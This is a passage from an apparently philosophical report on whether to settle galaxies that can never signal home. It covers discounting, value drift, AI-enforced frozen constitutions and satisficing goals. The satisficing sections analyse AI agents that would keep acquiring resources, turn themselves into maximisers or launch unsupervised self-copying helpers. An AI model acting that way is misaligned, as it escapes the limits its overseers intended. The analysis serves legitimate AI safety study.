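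For a mortal founder, the two cases are nearly the same. A person who launches probes at nine-tenths of light speed and lives another 50 years will hear nothing from any settlement more than about 24 light years away, which rules out every other galaxy. The return-signal radius matters only to founders that can wait billions of years, as a machine or a very stable institution might. Olson's comparison leaves open why remote descendants matter. They might matter simply as people, but then so would any settlers anywhere. Concern for them as family might fade as the relationship becomes more remote.

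### Does distance make a life count for less?

An agent could accept the total view for its own neighbourhood and still give distant lives less weight. Over these distances, even a small discount has large effects. If the weight fell by 1 per cent for every million light years, people in the Virgo cluster would keep about 60 per cent of their weight. But all the people the one-way region could hold at any one time, on Bostrom's conservative figure, would together count for less than one person at home.

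The philosopher Derek Parfit thought such a discount absurd. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he argued against economists' practice of giving less weight to later benefits and harms. He replied that lateness often goes together with things that do matter, and that we should count those things directly. For example, predictions about the far future are often less reliable, which makes a predicted death less likely to happen but no less important if it does. He said the same is true of space. Our families and fellow citizens mostly live near us, yet nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts "at a rate of n percent per yard".

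Parfit's argument was about time and took the neutrality of space as a premise, so it gives someone who cares less about distant places no reason to change. His method is more useful here than his comparison of time with space. A distant settlement may be more likely to fail and may take more resources to reach, but an agent can allow for both without giving the settlers' lives less weight. The remaining differences are that the settlers will be strangers and that nobody at home will be able to talk to them.

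Some philosophers think that nearness matters in itself, a view Frances Kamm has defended at length, but a weight that depends on distance alone does not single out the one-way region. A galaxy just outside the return-signal radius is barely farther away than one just inside it. The radius also depends on the probes' speed. A settlement 6 billion light years away can report home if its founders travelled at nine-tenths of light speed, but not if they travelled at half light speed.

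Discounting for time would weaken the case for settling distant galaxies more. A probe travelling at nine-tenths of light speed takes about 19 billion years to reach a galaxy 10 billion light years away. If welfare lost just one part in 100 million of its weight each year, settlers in the Virgo cluster would begin with more than half the weight of people today, but settlers in that distant galaxy would begin with less than 10⁻⁸⁰. A constant discount rate like this makes the one-way region practically worthless, even to an agent that doesn't discount for distance.

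Even philosophers who defend some preference for nearer generations don't usually go that far. Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* bases such a preference on partiality (𝛿 is economists' symbol for the rate at which welfare loses weight purely because it is later). He cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking they have a lower moral status, and he argues that people may likewise care more about their children than about their great-grandchildren. But he treats this partiality as an addition to the concern owed to everyone, and only the addition shrinks for later generations. Parfit had likewise argued that our own descendants should never count for less than strangers. Mogensen calculates that a discount of 1.5 per cent a year over 500 years would mean valuing one of us more than 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would require too much clan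 loyalty.

He argues that such limits largely disappear when humanity acts as a whole, as it does on climate change. The next generation are then "our" children collectively, and later generations are more distant relatives of us all. A civilisation deciding together whether to settle other galaxies might reason the same way and put its near future first. Partiality can therefore affect how much a civilisation should spend on distant settlements, but they still have value because the settlers have the general claim that any person has.

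Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, bases moral nearness on shared influence instead of kinship. An agent's "region of moral concern" is everything it could still affect, and Lloyd suggests that agents owe each other more when their regions overlap more. This makes nearness in time matter, but not nearness in space, at least for the duty to save lives. If you could save either of two people from dying at the same future moment, your region overlaps equally with both of theirs, wherever they are.

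Lloyd's diagrams leave out cosmic expansion, but the result carries over. Anything the settlers could affect, the founder could also affect at launch by way of the settlers, so the founder's region contains all of theirs. The size of the settlers' region depends on when they live and not on where. A distant settlement has a smaller region only because the probe takes longer to get there. Lloyd also keeps a minimum: no gap in time is so long that we should save one person today instead of a billion people then. If duties add up across people, this means that a future life counts for at least a billionth of a present one, and a galaxy of 10²¹ people would still count for as much as a trillion people today. (Saving people is not the same as creating them, so a defender of a person-affecting view could accept Lloyd's minimum and still see no reason to launch.)

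Someone who cares about people elsewhere but gives the one-way region no weight at all would need to hold that moral concern requires interaction. If the interaction must be two-way, the settlers of that region have no claim on anyone at home, but neither do people living in the year 3000, from whom we will never hear, and most of us think it would be wrong to leave leaking nuclear waste for them. If one-way influence is enough, the founder has a strong connection to the settlers, who exist because of its decision and live under conditions it helped to choose.

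The founder's connection to the settlers matters most when things go wrong. Parfit thought that partiality does not extend to inflicting grave harms. On his view, if a government's nuclear tests would kill several people, it may not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims will be foreigners. Mogensen disagrees, since it seems worse to divert a runaway trolley towards your own child than towards a stranger. He adds that policies with large effects change who will be born, so it is hard to say that they harm the people who exist as a result. Settlers are an extreme case, because none of them would have existed without the launch. They may have no complaint against the founder if their lives are worth living. But if their lives are so bad that it would have been better never to have lived, it is hard to see how their distance could excuse the founder.

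Lloyd also mentions what he calls "spooky" duties, which concern events that affect a person's interests without physically affecting the person. Some philosophers believe that destroying an artist's work after her death makes her life go worse. If they are right, a settlement in the one-way region could make its founders' lives go better or worse by completing or ruining their project, even though no signal from it would ever reach them. An agent that cared only about the people at home would then have a stake in the one-way region, although its goal would not be strictly spatially local.

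### When a settlement is worth less than nothing

An agent can give every life the same weight without knowing whether a settlement will be good or bad. Bostrom assumes that the future lives in his calculation would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But settlers who could provide them may not want to.

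The expected value of a settlement to its founder is

EV = pG − qH − C,

where p is the chance that the settlement keeps the founder's aims, G is the good it does if it keeps them, q is the chance of a bad outcome, H is the harm in that case, and C is what the resources used for the launch would have been worth elsewhere. The chances p and q need not add up to 1, since the probe might be lost or the settlers might build something that the founder neither likes nor dislikes.

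Suppose settlement spreads outward in hops of 10 million light years, and each new settlement has a 99.9 per cent chance of inheriting the previous one's aims. A settlement that has lost the founder's aims never passes them on, and one in ten such settlements turns out badly. Let G be 100, H be 500 and C be 1.

- **5 billion light years away, after 500 hops:** p is about 0.61 and q is about 0.04, so EV ≈ 60.6 − 19.7 − 1, or about 40.
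- **12 billion light years away, after 1,200 hops:** p is about 0.30 and q is about 0.07, so EV ≈ 30.1 − 35.0 − 1, or about −6.

The sign changes at about 10.8 billion light years. Every life has the same weight in this example, and distance matters only because a longer chain gives the aims more chances to change.

The founder can't rely on an instruction to stop at 10.8 billion light years, because the settlements that have lost its aims are the most likely to ignore the instruction. If the chain continues as far as probes at nine-tenths of light speed can reach, the expected losses far out almost cancel the gains closer in, since most of the volume is far out. This founder wants the galaxies settled in a particular way, so Olson's observation that expansion can continue even if values drift doesn't help it.

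Sending every probe directly from home would replace a thousand copying steps with one. On the same figures, almost every settlement would start with the right aims, however far away it was. But the founder would have to launch billions of probes itself, and they would have to leave fast enough to coast the whole way. Their aims could still change after landing.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ratio of H to G. With H at 500, the settlement 5 billion light years away is well worth founding, but it stops being worthwhile if H is more than about 15 times G. People with suffering-focused views, who think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, might well put the ratio higher than that. In the most extreme version of these views, happy lives add nothing, so G is zero and every settlement has negative value unless it relieves suffering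 that would have happened anyway.

JordanStone, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance at close to 100 per cent that at least one of thousands of independent, advanced colonies will create trillions of suffering digital minds, if digital minds can suffer at all. This is plausible, because if each of 5,000 colonies independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. But under the same assumptions, the expected numbers of good and terrible colonies both grow in proportion to the total. The near-certainty of one terrible colony is therefore a decisive reason against settlement only if no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for it, or if that colony could ruin the others.

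JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that one colony could ruin the others, for example by releasing hostile self-replicating machines or triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at close to light speed. With many independent groups and enough time, somebody would eventually cause such a disaster unless a very effective government prevented it. The argument is about a single galaxy, where everything stays within reach of everything else. A disaster that began in the one-way region after the settlers arrived could destroy the settlement's neighbours but could never reach home. A dangerous settlement would therefore be safest for people at home if it were in that region, but they could do nothing to help its victims.

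### How many settlements can home still correct?

In most of the settled volume, home cannot raise p or lower q once the settlement exists. A correction takes at least two signals, a report of the problem from the settlement and a reply from home. A third would tell home whether the settlers had acted on the reply. Olson's formula for the greatest distance that allows n signals implies that at least n are possible for a share 1/(1 + vn)³ of settled galaxies.

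| Probe speed (fraction of light speed) | Can report home | Can also receive a reply | Can also answer the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 58% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| approaching 1 | 12.5% (1/8) | 3.7% (1/27) | 1.6% (1/64) |

Slower probes leave a larger share of the settlements under some control, but only because they don't reach the more distant galaxies. The number of galaxies that could receive a reply rises with speed, from roughly 310 million at half the speed of light to 660 million at nine-tenths, assuming Ord's total of 20 billion galaxies.

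Even where a correction is possible, it may come far too late. A probe sent at nine-tenths of light speed to found a settlement 5 billion light years away would arrive about 7 billion years after launch. If the settlers reported a problem on arrival, the report would take roughly 10 billion years to reach home. Because space keeps expanding, the reply would take another 30 billion years, so the settlers would wait about 40 billion years for advice.

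### Fixing the aims before launch

An agent that wants a particular outcome in the one-way region has to build almost all its influence into the probe. *Far Coordination*, an online essay that describes its ideas as early and rough, suggests how distant groups might act together when they can't communicate at all. It assumes that minds are computations, which give the same result wherever they run, and that copies of them can be as accurate as one likes.

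Before a colony ship leaves, the parent civilisation freezes its system of government and gives the colony a matching one. It could then fill the colony's offices with exact copies of its own leaders, who start with the same values and ways of deciding. Alternatively, the colony could choose its own leaders but carry simulations of the parent's leaders and consult them on important decisions. The parent would keep simulations of the colony's leaders too, and both sides would agree in advance how much weight to give the simulated advice.

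The essay itself raises several difficulties. Copies have different experiences after they separate, which may change their values or how they make decisions. Small errors in the simulations could also add up over long periods or across many leaders. The colony could reduce random errors by running the same simulated decision many times, but this wouldn't correct a mistake that every run repeats. Between nearby stars, the two sides could exchange information every so often, perhaps once in a million years, and make new simulations, but they can't do this in the one-way region.

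A simulation of the founders may therefore no longer match the leaders at home a billion years later. That is a problem if the colony is supposed to agree with home, because the simulation will mislead it and nobody will ever notice. But if the founders want their original aims carried out, it doesn't matter that the leaders at home now want something else. In that case, the colony only has to keep following the simulation.

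*Far Coordination* therefore considers freezing the leaders' core values, or writing them into a permanent constitution that AI systems could enforce. It concludes that a civilisation must choose between coordinating over arbitrarily long distances and letting its values develop. If only the leaders' values were frozen, ordinary citizens' values might drift until the government seemed archaic and oppressive, so the citizens' values might need freezing too. A society that can't change may also cope badly with surprises.

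Freezing a settlement's values also preserves the founder's mistakes. If ancient Athens could have sent out settlements with permanent values, it might have established slavery in billions of galaxies. In the formula, freezing raises p, the chance that the settlement keeps the founder's aims, but p doesn't measure whether those aims are good. The founder could reduce the danger by fixing only very general aims and letting the settlers correct their beliefs about how to achieve them. It might even fix a procedure for revising the aims. That would let the settlers do better than the founder, but it would also make them more likely to end up with aims the founder would have hated.

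The essay also points out that identical settlements have the same weaknesses, so an internal failure that destroys one may destroy them all. These shared weaknesses don't by themselves lower the expected total, since a 10 per cent chance of losing everything has the same expected loss as certainly losing a tenth. But they remove the safety people usually hope to gain by spreading out.

As a compromise, the essay suggests thinking for a very long time before writing the constitution, then letting settlements develop freely within its limits. Neighbouring settlements could form "cells" that keep in touch internally and drift apart from other cells. The essay mentions galaxies, clusters and superclusters as possible cells, but only groups that gravity holds together would stay in contact permanently.

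A founder can take its time. Bostrom argues that, on the total view, making sure settlement happens at all matters far more than making it happen soon. He estimates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The same reasoning applies to p. On Ord's figures, a 50-million-year delay puts about 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If the founder used that time to raise p from 60 to 61 per cent, it would gain more than it lost.

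The founder could also begin with a trial. The first report from a settlement in the Virgo cluster would arrive after a little over 100 million years, by which time about 2 per cent of the reachable galaxies would have moved out of reach. That report would show whether the founder's aims had survived the journey, but not whether they would last. The founder would learn much more by watching the settlement for a billion years, but by then about a fifth of the galaxies it could have settled would be out of reach.

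## What does a satisfaction threshold change?

Someone who accepts the total view can always use another galaxy. So can a machine that wants as much energy as possible at home, as long as the galaxy is close enough for some to be sent back. Many goals are easier to satisfy. A civilisation might want only that a flourishing society always exists somewhere, or that its own galaxy has enough energy for everyone who lives there. One might expect an agent with such a goal to settle what it needs and then stop.

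Whether it would stop depends partly on what "satisficing" means, because people use the word for both a way of choosing and a kind of goal. An agent that follows a satisficing rule takes an option it considers good enough, even if it thinks there is a better one. An agent with a satisficing goal gets no value from anything beyond a threshold, but it still chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

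### Choosing what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the satisficing rule to describe how people with limited information make decisions. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, explains it as a rule for when to stop searching. A diner who follows it walks along a cafeteria counter and takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser keeps looking until the counter ends or time runs out, then takes the best meal on offer.

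A more careful optimiser also considers the cost of looking, and stops as soon as

(chance of finding something better) × (value of finding it) − (cost of looking further)

falls below zero. This diner may choose the same meal as the satisficer, but needs some idea of what is farther along the counter. The satisficer needs only a standard.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing partly because people who always try to get the most out of a situation suffer trouble and anxiety that others avoid. Schmidtz replies that this is a reason not to optimise every part of one's life separately. Someone who wants life as a whole to go as well as possible will still settle for an adequate toothpaste. But if all the options are already in view and clearly ranked, Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of choosing a worse one.

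Schmidtz also separates satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants. Someone who would be satisfied with a million dollars by the age of thirty is a satisficer, but not a moderate one. A threshold for settling galaxies can be immoderate too. A civilisation that would be content with 5 billion flourishing galaxies has a satiable goal, but if its probes travel at nine-tenths of light speed, only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough to report home. It would have to settle at least 3 billion more in the one-way region.

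As a moral theory, the satisficing rule allows people to do less good than they could, as long as the result is good enough. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version he considers also allows people to actively prevent a better outcome. Suppose ten self-copying probes are each about to fill a galaxy with happy people, and their founder agrees that filling ten galaxies would be better than filling one but considers one good enough. A simple satisficing rule would permit the founder to destroy nine of the probes for no reason.

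One reply is that people may do less than the best only when doing the best would require a large personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this doesn't solve the problem. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) offers a version that Rogers believes meets Bradley's criteria and respects the intuitions behind the objection. Another possible repair is to limit the effort morality can demand, but require people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. The founder could then decline to build more probes if that would take too much effort, but would not be allowed to spend effort destroying the ones already on their way.

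Bradley's objection has much less force against an agent with a satisficing goal. If the agent's utility stops rising at one flourishing galaxy, ten are no better than one by its own standards, and destroying the other nine prevents nothing it values. Most people would think those values were bad, but the agent is not making a mistake about how to pursue them.

### Why an agent may keep going after it has enough

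Bostrom's best-known example of a satiable goal, in *Superintelligence*, is a machine that has to make at least a million paperclips. Its utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. After making a million, it will be very confident but not certain, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. It can raise the probability slightly by making more paperclips. If the goal is exactly a million, it can recount and inspect them, or build better computers to check its reasoning.

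Suppose the first count leaves a one in a thousand chance that the machine has failed, and each further check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. Ten more checks would reduce the doubt to one in 10¹³. An eleventh would reduce it by less than one in 10¹³, but if the machine has no other use for its resources, running that check is still the best use of them. Greater certainty still has value under the flat utility function, even though further paperclips have none.

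Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficing rule, which lets a machine stop once its expected success is high enough, may not make the machine safer if it can modify itself. In his example, a machine with a target of nine expected paperclips can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. But a paperclip maximiser will always make at least as many paperclips, on average, as a paperclip satisficer, so an easy solution for a satisficer that is falling short of nine is to turn itself into a maximiser.

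A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which this is the only solution. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, takes part in a game show that begins with the toss of a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss her expected total is

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

As a maximiser she would wait for the ten, and her expected total would be

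½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the maximiser reaches the target, so Sally the satisficer has reason to become one.

The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could choose a complete strategy before the toss and stick to it, she could plan to turn down the nine. She would act like a maximiser in that game without becoming one, and in an easier game she could go back to accepting whatever was good enough. Another commenter thought that Armstrong had put the threshold in the wrong place. If Sally's utility stopped rising at nine paperclips, she would gain nothing by becoming a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong answered that she would then already be a maximiser of a bounded utility function. That seems right, and it means she would face the problem Bostrom described, of a machine that can't stop checking.

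The two kinds of satisficer also treat risk differently. Suppose one plan is certain to produce 20 paperclips, and another has a 90 per cent chance of producing a huge number and a 10 per cent chance of producing none. An agent that wants an expected total of at least nine finds both plans good enough. An agent whose utility rises by one with each paperclip, up to a maximum of nine, prefers the certain 20, because they give it a utility of 9, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

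Even a satisficer that stays a satisficer may create something that doesn't stop. A third commenter pointed out that the simplest way to reach a target is often to build a helper that gathers as much as it can. The helper may carry on unsupervised after its maker has enough. A self-copying probe could easily be such a helper: an agent that needed ten settlements might find it easiest to launch one probe and let it copy itself. Without a reliable instruction to stop, the probe's descendants might settle billions of galaxies.

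### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes machines that would not maximise anything of this kind. In the simplest version, the machine tries to make the expected value of a chosen quantity equal a given target, so exceeding the target counts as a miss just as falling short does. If each settlement has a 50 per cent chance of surviving and the target is an expected five survivors, the machine will launch ten probes. An eleventh would raise the expected number to 5.5, so the machine has a reason not to launch it.

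Unlike Bostrom's machine, this one also has no reason to keep checking whether it has succeeded, because its target is an average and not a probability of success. But this makes the choice of target important. If the target were one expected survivor, the machine could launch two probes and accept a 25 per cent chance that neither settlement survived. A single attempt with a one in a million chance of producing a million settlements would give the same average. The designs therefore add other criteria for choosing among plans that meet the target, such as changing the world as little as possible.

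These designs are still at an early stage. One unsolved problem, similar to the problem with helpers, is that a machine that never maximises anything itself could still reach its target by getting another machine to maximise for it.

### If the threshold is at home

Suppose Bostrom's machine must ensure that a million paperclips exist in the Milky Way. Settlements in other galaxies could help it check the count, replace damaged paperclips or guard against attack, but only if they are within the return-signal radius. It therefore has no reason to settle beyond that radius to become more certain that it has met its goal.

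A machine with a satisfaction threshold may want to go just as far as one that wants unlimited paperclips in the Milky Way. Each check that it has met the threshold leaves less doubt for the next one to remove, so its gains shrink much faster, but small gains are enough if it has no other use for its resources. In practice, a slight interest in anything else would make it stop much sooner.

Distant settlements could help a kind of civilisation survive without making the one at home any safer. Ten copies of the Milky Way's civilisation in the one-way region would not make the original any more likely to survive, so they would provide no insurance for an agent whose threshold concerns home.

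### If the threshold can be met anywhere

Now suppose the agent wants at least one flourishing civilisation to survive somewhere. This goal is aggregative, but one success is enough. If n settlements each survive with probability s, and their failures are independent, the probability that at least one survives is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 0.5, the probability that at least one settlement succeeds is 50 per cent with one settlement, 75 per cent with two, and 99.9 per cent with ten. An eleventh, though identical to the others, adds only about 0.05 percentage points because it matters only if the first ten all fail.

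The formula assumes that one settlement's failure doesn't make another's more likely. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Ord's book *The Precipice*, which notes that many risks are correlated across planets, including disease, war, tyranny and permanently locking in bad values. The paper adds that even settlements safe from physical attack could receive hostile AI or dangerous ideologies by radio.

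In the one-way region, isolation is an advantage. Ten settlements could be spread as evenly as possible over a sphere around home with a radius of 8 billion light years. Probes travelling there at nine-tenths of light speed would use 8.9 billion light years of the distance budget, leaving 7.7 billion. Each settlement would be about 8.7 billion light years from its nearest neighbour, so a disaster in one could never reach another. A disaster that began at home after the probes arrived couldn't reach the settlements either, but one that spread at light speed could if it began before the probes had covered about 97 per cent of the journey.

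The expansion of space protects these settlements, not the speed of the probes. If two probes leave home in opposite directions at seven-tenths of light speed, each moves at only about 0.94 of light speed relative to the other, so a signal from one can still catch up with the other. A commenter on JordanStone's essay about interstellar travel was corrected by another commenter after suggesting that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly light speed would separate at almost twice that speed and so be safe from each other's disasters. Settlements 10 million light years apart would stay within each other's reach for roughly 130 billion years.

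*Inter-cluster travel would end unawareness*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a probe sent to a distant cluster should wait to start a civilisation until the cluster has drifted out of contact with its neighbours and the danger has passed. In the meantime, the probe would take the cluster's stars apart into bodies the size of Jupiter so that their matter didn't burn away. The essay argues that many such isolated civilisations could push the risk of extinction towards zero.

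Isolated settlements also cannot help each other. Suppose that help from other settlements would raise each one's chance of survival from 50 to 90 per cent, but that contact would also create a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that destroyed them all. With two settlements, the chance that at least one survived would be 98 per cent with contact, compared with 75 per cent in isolation. Isolation would be better from seven settlements upwards, and with ten it would give a 99.9 per cent chance, compared with 99.0 per cent with contact.

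An agent that wanted as many surviving settlements as possible would choose contact in all these cases. With ten settlements, it could expect about nine survivors with contact and five without. So two agents that both count outcomes everywhere can disagree about isolation because one needs only a single success.

### Failures with a shared cause

Isolation stops failures from spreading, but it doesn't help if all the settlements have the same fault from the start. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the probes have a design flaw that will eventually ruin every settlement. If each would otherwise survive with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one of ten survives is

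0.9 × 99.9% ≈ 89.9%.

No number of additional settlements can raise the chance of meeting the threshold above 90 per cent. A billion more would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the chance of the flaw would add about five percentage points.

The agent could also use different designs. If five of the ten settlements used one design and five another, and each design had an independent 10 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one settlement survived would be about 98.4 per cent. The agent would recover most of the missing security without launching more probes.

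*Inter-cluster travel would end unawareness* runs into the same limit in another part of its plan. It proposes that simple AI systems should keep each settlement's conditions fixed and copy themselves only when several of them have compared their code and found it identical. This relies on John von Neumann's 1956 result that a designer can build a very reliable system from unreliable parts if the parts don't fail too often. The method works only while failures are independent, and the essay concedes that identical copies add no protection against an intelligent attacker who can exploit their shared design.

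### How many backups are worth launching?

If each launch means giving up something the agent values, an agent whose goal needs only one surviving settlement has reason to found few of them. When each settlement survives independently with probability 0.5, the first adds ½ to the probability of success, the second adds ¼, and the nth adds 0.5ⁿ. Suppose the agent gives up a billionth of the value of certain success with each launch. It then has reason to found the 29th settlement but not the 30th. If it gave up a billion times less per launch, it would want only 30 more settlements.

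Even if each settlement had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving, the agent would stop after about 1,600 at the original price, leaving nearly all the galaxies it could reach unsettled. It would still have good reason to put some of those backup settlements in the one-way region.

A higher threshold requires more launches, but proportionally few extra launches to guard against bad luck. If each launch had a 50 per cent chance of producing a surviving settlement, an agent that wanted a million of them would need about 2,004,400 launches to be 99.9 per cent sure of getting them. That is only 4,400 more than the two million that would produce a million settlements on average, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over so many independent attempts.

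A bounded utility function that approaches its limit gradually gives a result in between. Suppose n surviving settlements are worth n/(n + 1), so that one is worth ½, nine are worth 0.9, and no number is worth 1. If each launch used resources worth a billionth of that limit to the agent, it would stop after about 31,600 settlements, even if every launch were certain to succeed. If launches used nothing the agent valued, it would never stop.

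### When spending resources costs the agent nothing

Olson's argument that an agent with a purely local goal would stop expanding has a gap when that goal is satiable. A launch always uses matter and energy, but the agent loses utility only if it could otherwise have used them for something it values.

Suppose a government cares only that everyone in the Milky Way has enough energy for the next trillion years, and it has already stored more than enough. Sending some of the surplus to the one-way region wouldn't change its expected utility, so it is indifferent to whether it does so.

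The paperclip example helps explain why the government would keep its surplus energy. The government can't be completely certain that it has enough, and every bit of surplus makes a shortage slightly less likely. Sending some away would therefore make it slightly less secure, which is reason enough not to launch if the launch brings no benefit.

This works only while more resources at home would reduce the remaining doubt, and at some point they may not. The only doubt left might be about something no amount of energy could change, such as whether the laws of physics will allow the stores to last. The government might also round probabilities, treating anything above 99.9999 per cent as certain. Or it might follow a satisficing rule, under which every plan above its standard is acceptable, including many that waste most of the surplus.

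When several plans meet the threshold, the agent needs some other way to choose among them. A commenter on Armstrong's post remarked that such ties rarely happen to a maximiser in the real world but are much more likely for a satisficer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's weaker theorem also allows such ties.

The result depends on how the agent breaks ties between acceptable options. An agent that prefers to change as little as possible will stay at home. One that prefers to reach its threshold as quickly as possible has no guidance about what to do afterwards. An agent that picks at random from all the acceptable combinations of launches will almost certainly launch something. With only 20 galaxies there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and only one involves no launches. If the probes copy themselves, a single launch could settle a large part of the one-way region.

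The energy required is also unlikely to stop an agent that has a surplus. *Inter-cluster travel would end unawareness* roughly estimates that sending a probe to each of the 10 million clusters within reach would take about an hour and a half of the Sun's output, or about half a millisecond of output per cluster. An agent would have a reason to keep that energy if it had even a slight use for it at home, but not otherwise.

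An agent whose threshold can be met anywhere has nothing left to gain once it has enough backups, or earlier if enough of what it wants already exists elsewhere. It may then be indifferent to further settlements, even though they would count towards its goal.

For probes launched from home into the one-way region, the four combinations of scope and shape give these verdicts:

| Scope | Shape | Example of the goal | Is a one-way settlement worth founding? |
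|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | Unlimited | As many happy lives as possible, anywhere | Yes, out to the reach radius, if the expected good exceeds the expected harm and the cost |
| Aggregative | Satisficing | At least one flourishing civilisation survives somewhere | Yes, as an isolated backup, until another adds less security than it costs; indifferent if nothing more can be gained and launches cost nothing the agent values |
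| Local | Unlimited | As much energy as possible in the Milky Way | No, because it brings home nothing and uses resources home could have used |
| Local | Satisficing | Enough energy for everyone in the Milky Way | No, as long as spare resources could make home more secure; after that, the agent is indifferent and its tie-breaking rule decides |

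## Does it matter what already exists in the rest of the universe?

An agent that wants at least one flourishing civilisation to survive somewhere may already have what it wants, in a galaxy it will never see. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that the universe is at least 154 times the size of the part anyone can affect, because astronomers have found no sign that space curves back on itself. Nobody knows an upper limit. This report calls the good or bad that exists whatever the agent does "background value". For some goals, whether a new settlement is worth founding depends on it.

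### Goals that can ignore what they don't affect

Suppose an agent has to choose between populations X and Y, and a third population, Z, will exist either way. A goal is separable if, for every X, Y and Z,

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

An agent with a separable goal can leave Z out of its calculations. The total view is separable because Z adds the same amount to both sides. The other theories that Tarsney and Thomas call additive are separable too. They give each life a value that depends only on its own welfare, then add up the values. They include critical-level views, which subtract a fixed amount c from each life's welfare before adding, so a new life is an improvement only if its welfare is above c. They also include prioritarian views, which give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

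An agent with a purely local goal can ignore everything outside its home region, because nothing out there counts toward the goal. It may still have to consider what would happen at home anyway. For example, someone who wants the living room at 20 degrees doesn't need to light the fire if the sun will warm the room enough without it.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone in them, fails the locality test. *Average utilitarianism is non-local*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the view for making the morality of having a child depend on how many aliens there are a billion light years away and how happy they are.

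The same is true of founding a settlement, which raises the average only if the settlers are happier than the average of everyone else. Suppose 10 billion people live at home with a welfare of 6, and the founder could fill one galaxy with 10²¹ people whose welfare would be 5. The effect on the average depends on who lives beyond the event horizon:

| Population beyond the event horizon | Average without the settlement | Average with the settlement |
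|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 5 |
| 10²⁴ people with a welfare of 4 | 4 | 4.001 |
| 10²⁴ people with a welfare of 8 | 8 | 7.997 |

Life at home and in the settlement is the same in all three rows. The founder can't affect the people beyond the horizon and will never learn how they are doing now, but whether the settlement is good or bad depends on them.

The post concludes that average utilitarianism can't be calculated even in theory. A commenter replied that anyone who can reason about the far-future effects of an action should also be able to reason about the average happiness of aliens. This reply seems fair, since every goal about distant places relies on guesswork. It is harder to explain why the aliens should matter to the decision at all.

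### Counting only what one can affect

Several commenters suggested averaging only over people in the agent's future light cone, the region that light leaving here and now could ever reach. One argued that an averaging rule should cover only what the agent's actions could affect. Tarsney and Thomas call this a causal domain restriction, a term they take from Bostrom.

Under the restriction, settlers in the one-way region still count in full. They can never affect home, but a probe can reach the region, so they are in the founder's future light cone. In the example, the restriction removes only the people beyond the event horizon. All three rows then become identical to the first, and the settlement lowers the average from 6 to 5.

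The set of people who count would keep changing, though. About three galaxies a year cross the event horizon. If a very happy civilisation lived in one of them, its departure would lower the average among those left. A settlement that would previously have lowered the average might then raise it, even though nobody's life had changed.

Another commenter objected that agents in different places have different light cones, so they would measure the same consequences differently. Tarsney and Thomas show how two agents who accept the same theory can then reach an outcome that both think is worse than an available alternative. The agents in their example act at different times, but a founder and settlers in the one-way region have the same problem. The settlers can't affect home, so they leave everyone there out of their average, while the founder includes people in both places.

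Suppose the founder must first create either a person at home with a welfare of 0 or a person in the settlement with a welfare of −1. The settlers then add either three people with a welfare of 5 or one person with a welfare of 6. For simplicity, nobody else exists.

- **If the founder creates the person at home,** the settlers ignore that person and add the one with a welfare of 6. The founder's average is (0 + 6)/2 = 3.
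- **If the founder creates the person in the settlement,** the settlers have to include that person. Adding three people gives them an average of (−1 + 15)/4 = 3.5, and adding one gives only 2.5, so they add three. The founder's average is also 3.5.

So the founder creates someone whose life is not worth living, just to influence what the settlers do next. Both sides would have preferred an outcome with the person at home and three happy settlers, which gives the founder an average of 3.75 and the settlers 5. They could agree on this before the launch, but the settlers would have a reason to break the agreement on arrival, because creating one person with a welfare of 6 would give them a higher average.

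Tarsney and Thomas also have a more basic objection. It is easy to see why someone would want to make the world better, but much harder to see why they would want to improve their own future light cone if that made the world as a whole worse.

### When averages behave like totals

The main result of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* is that many theories that fail the separability test behave almost as if they passed it when the background population is large enough. The average view shows why. If n settlers with an average welfare of s join N other people with an average welfare of c, the overall average changes by

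n(s − c) / (N + n).

When N is much smaller than n, the change in the average is close to s − c for any number of settlers, so settling a billionth galaxy adds almost nothing. When N is much larger than n, the change is close to n(s − c)/N, so doubling the number of settlers roughly doubles it. In that case, an agent that wants to raise the average ranks its options almost exactly as a critical-level view would, with the background average c as the critical level.

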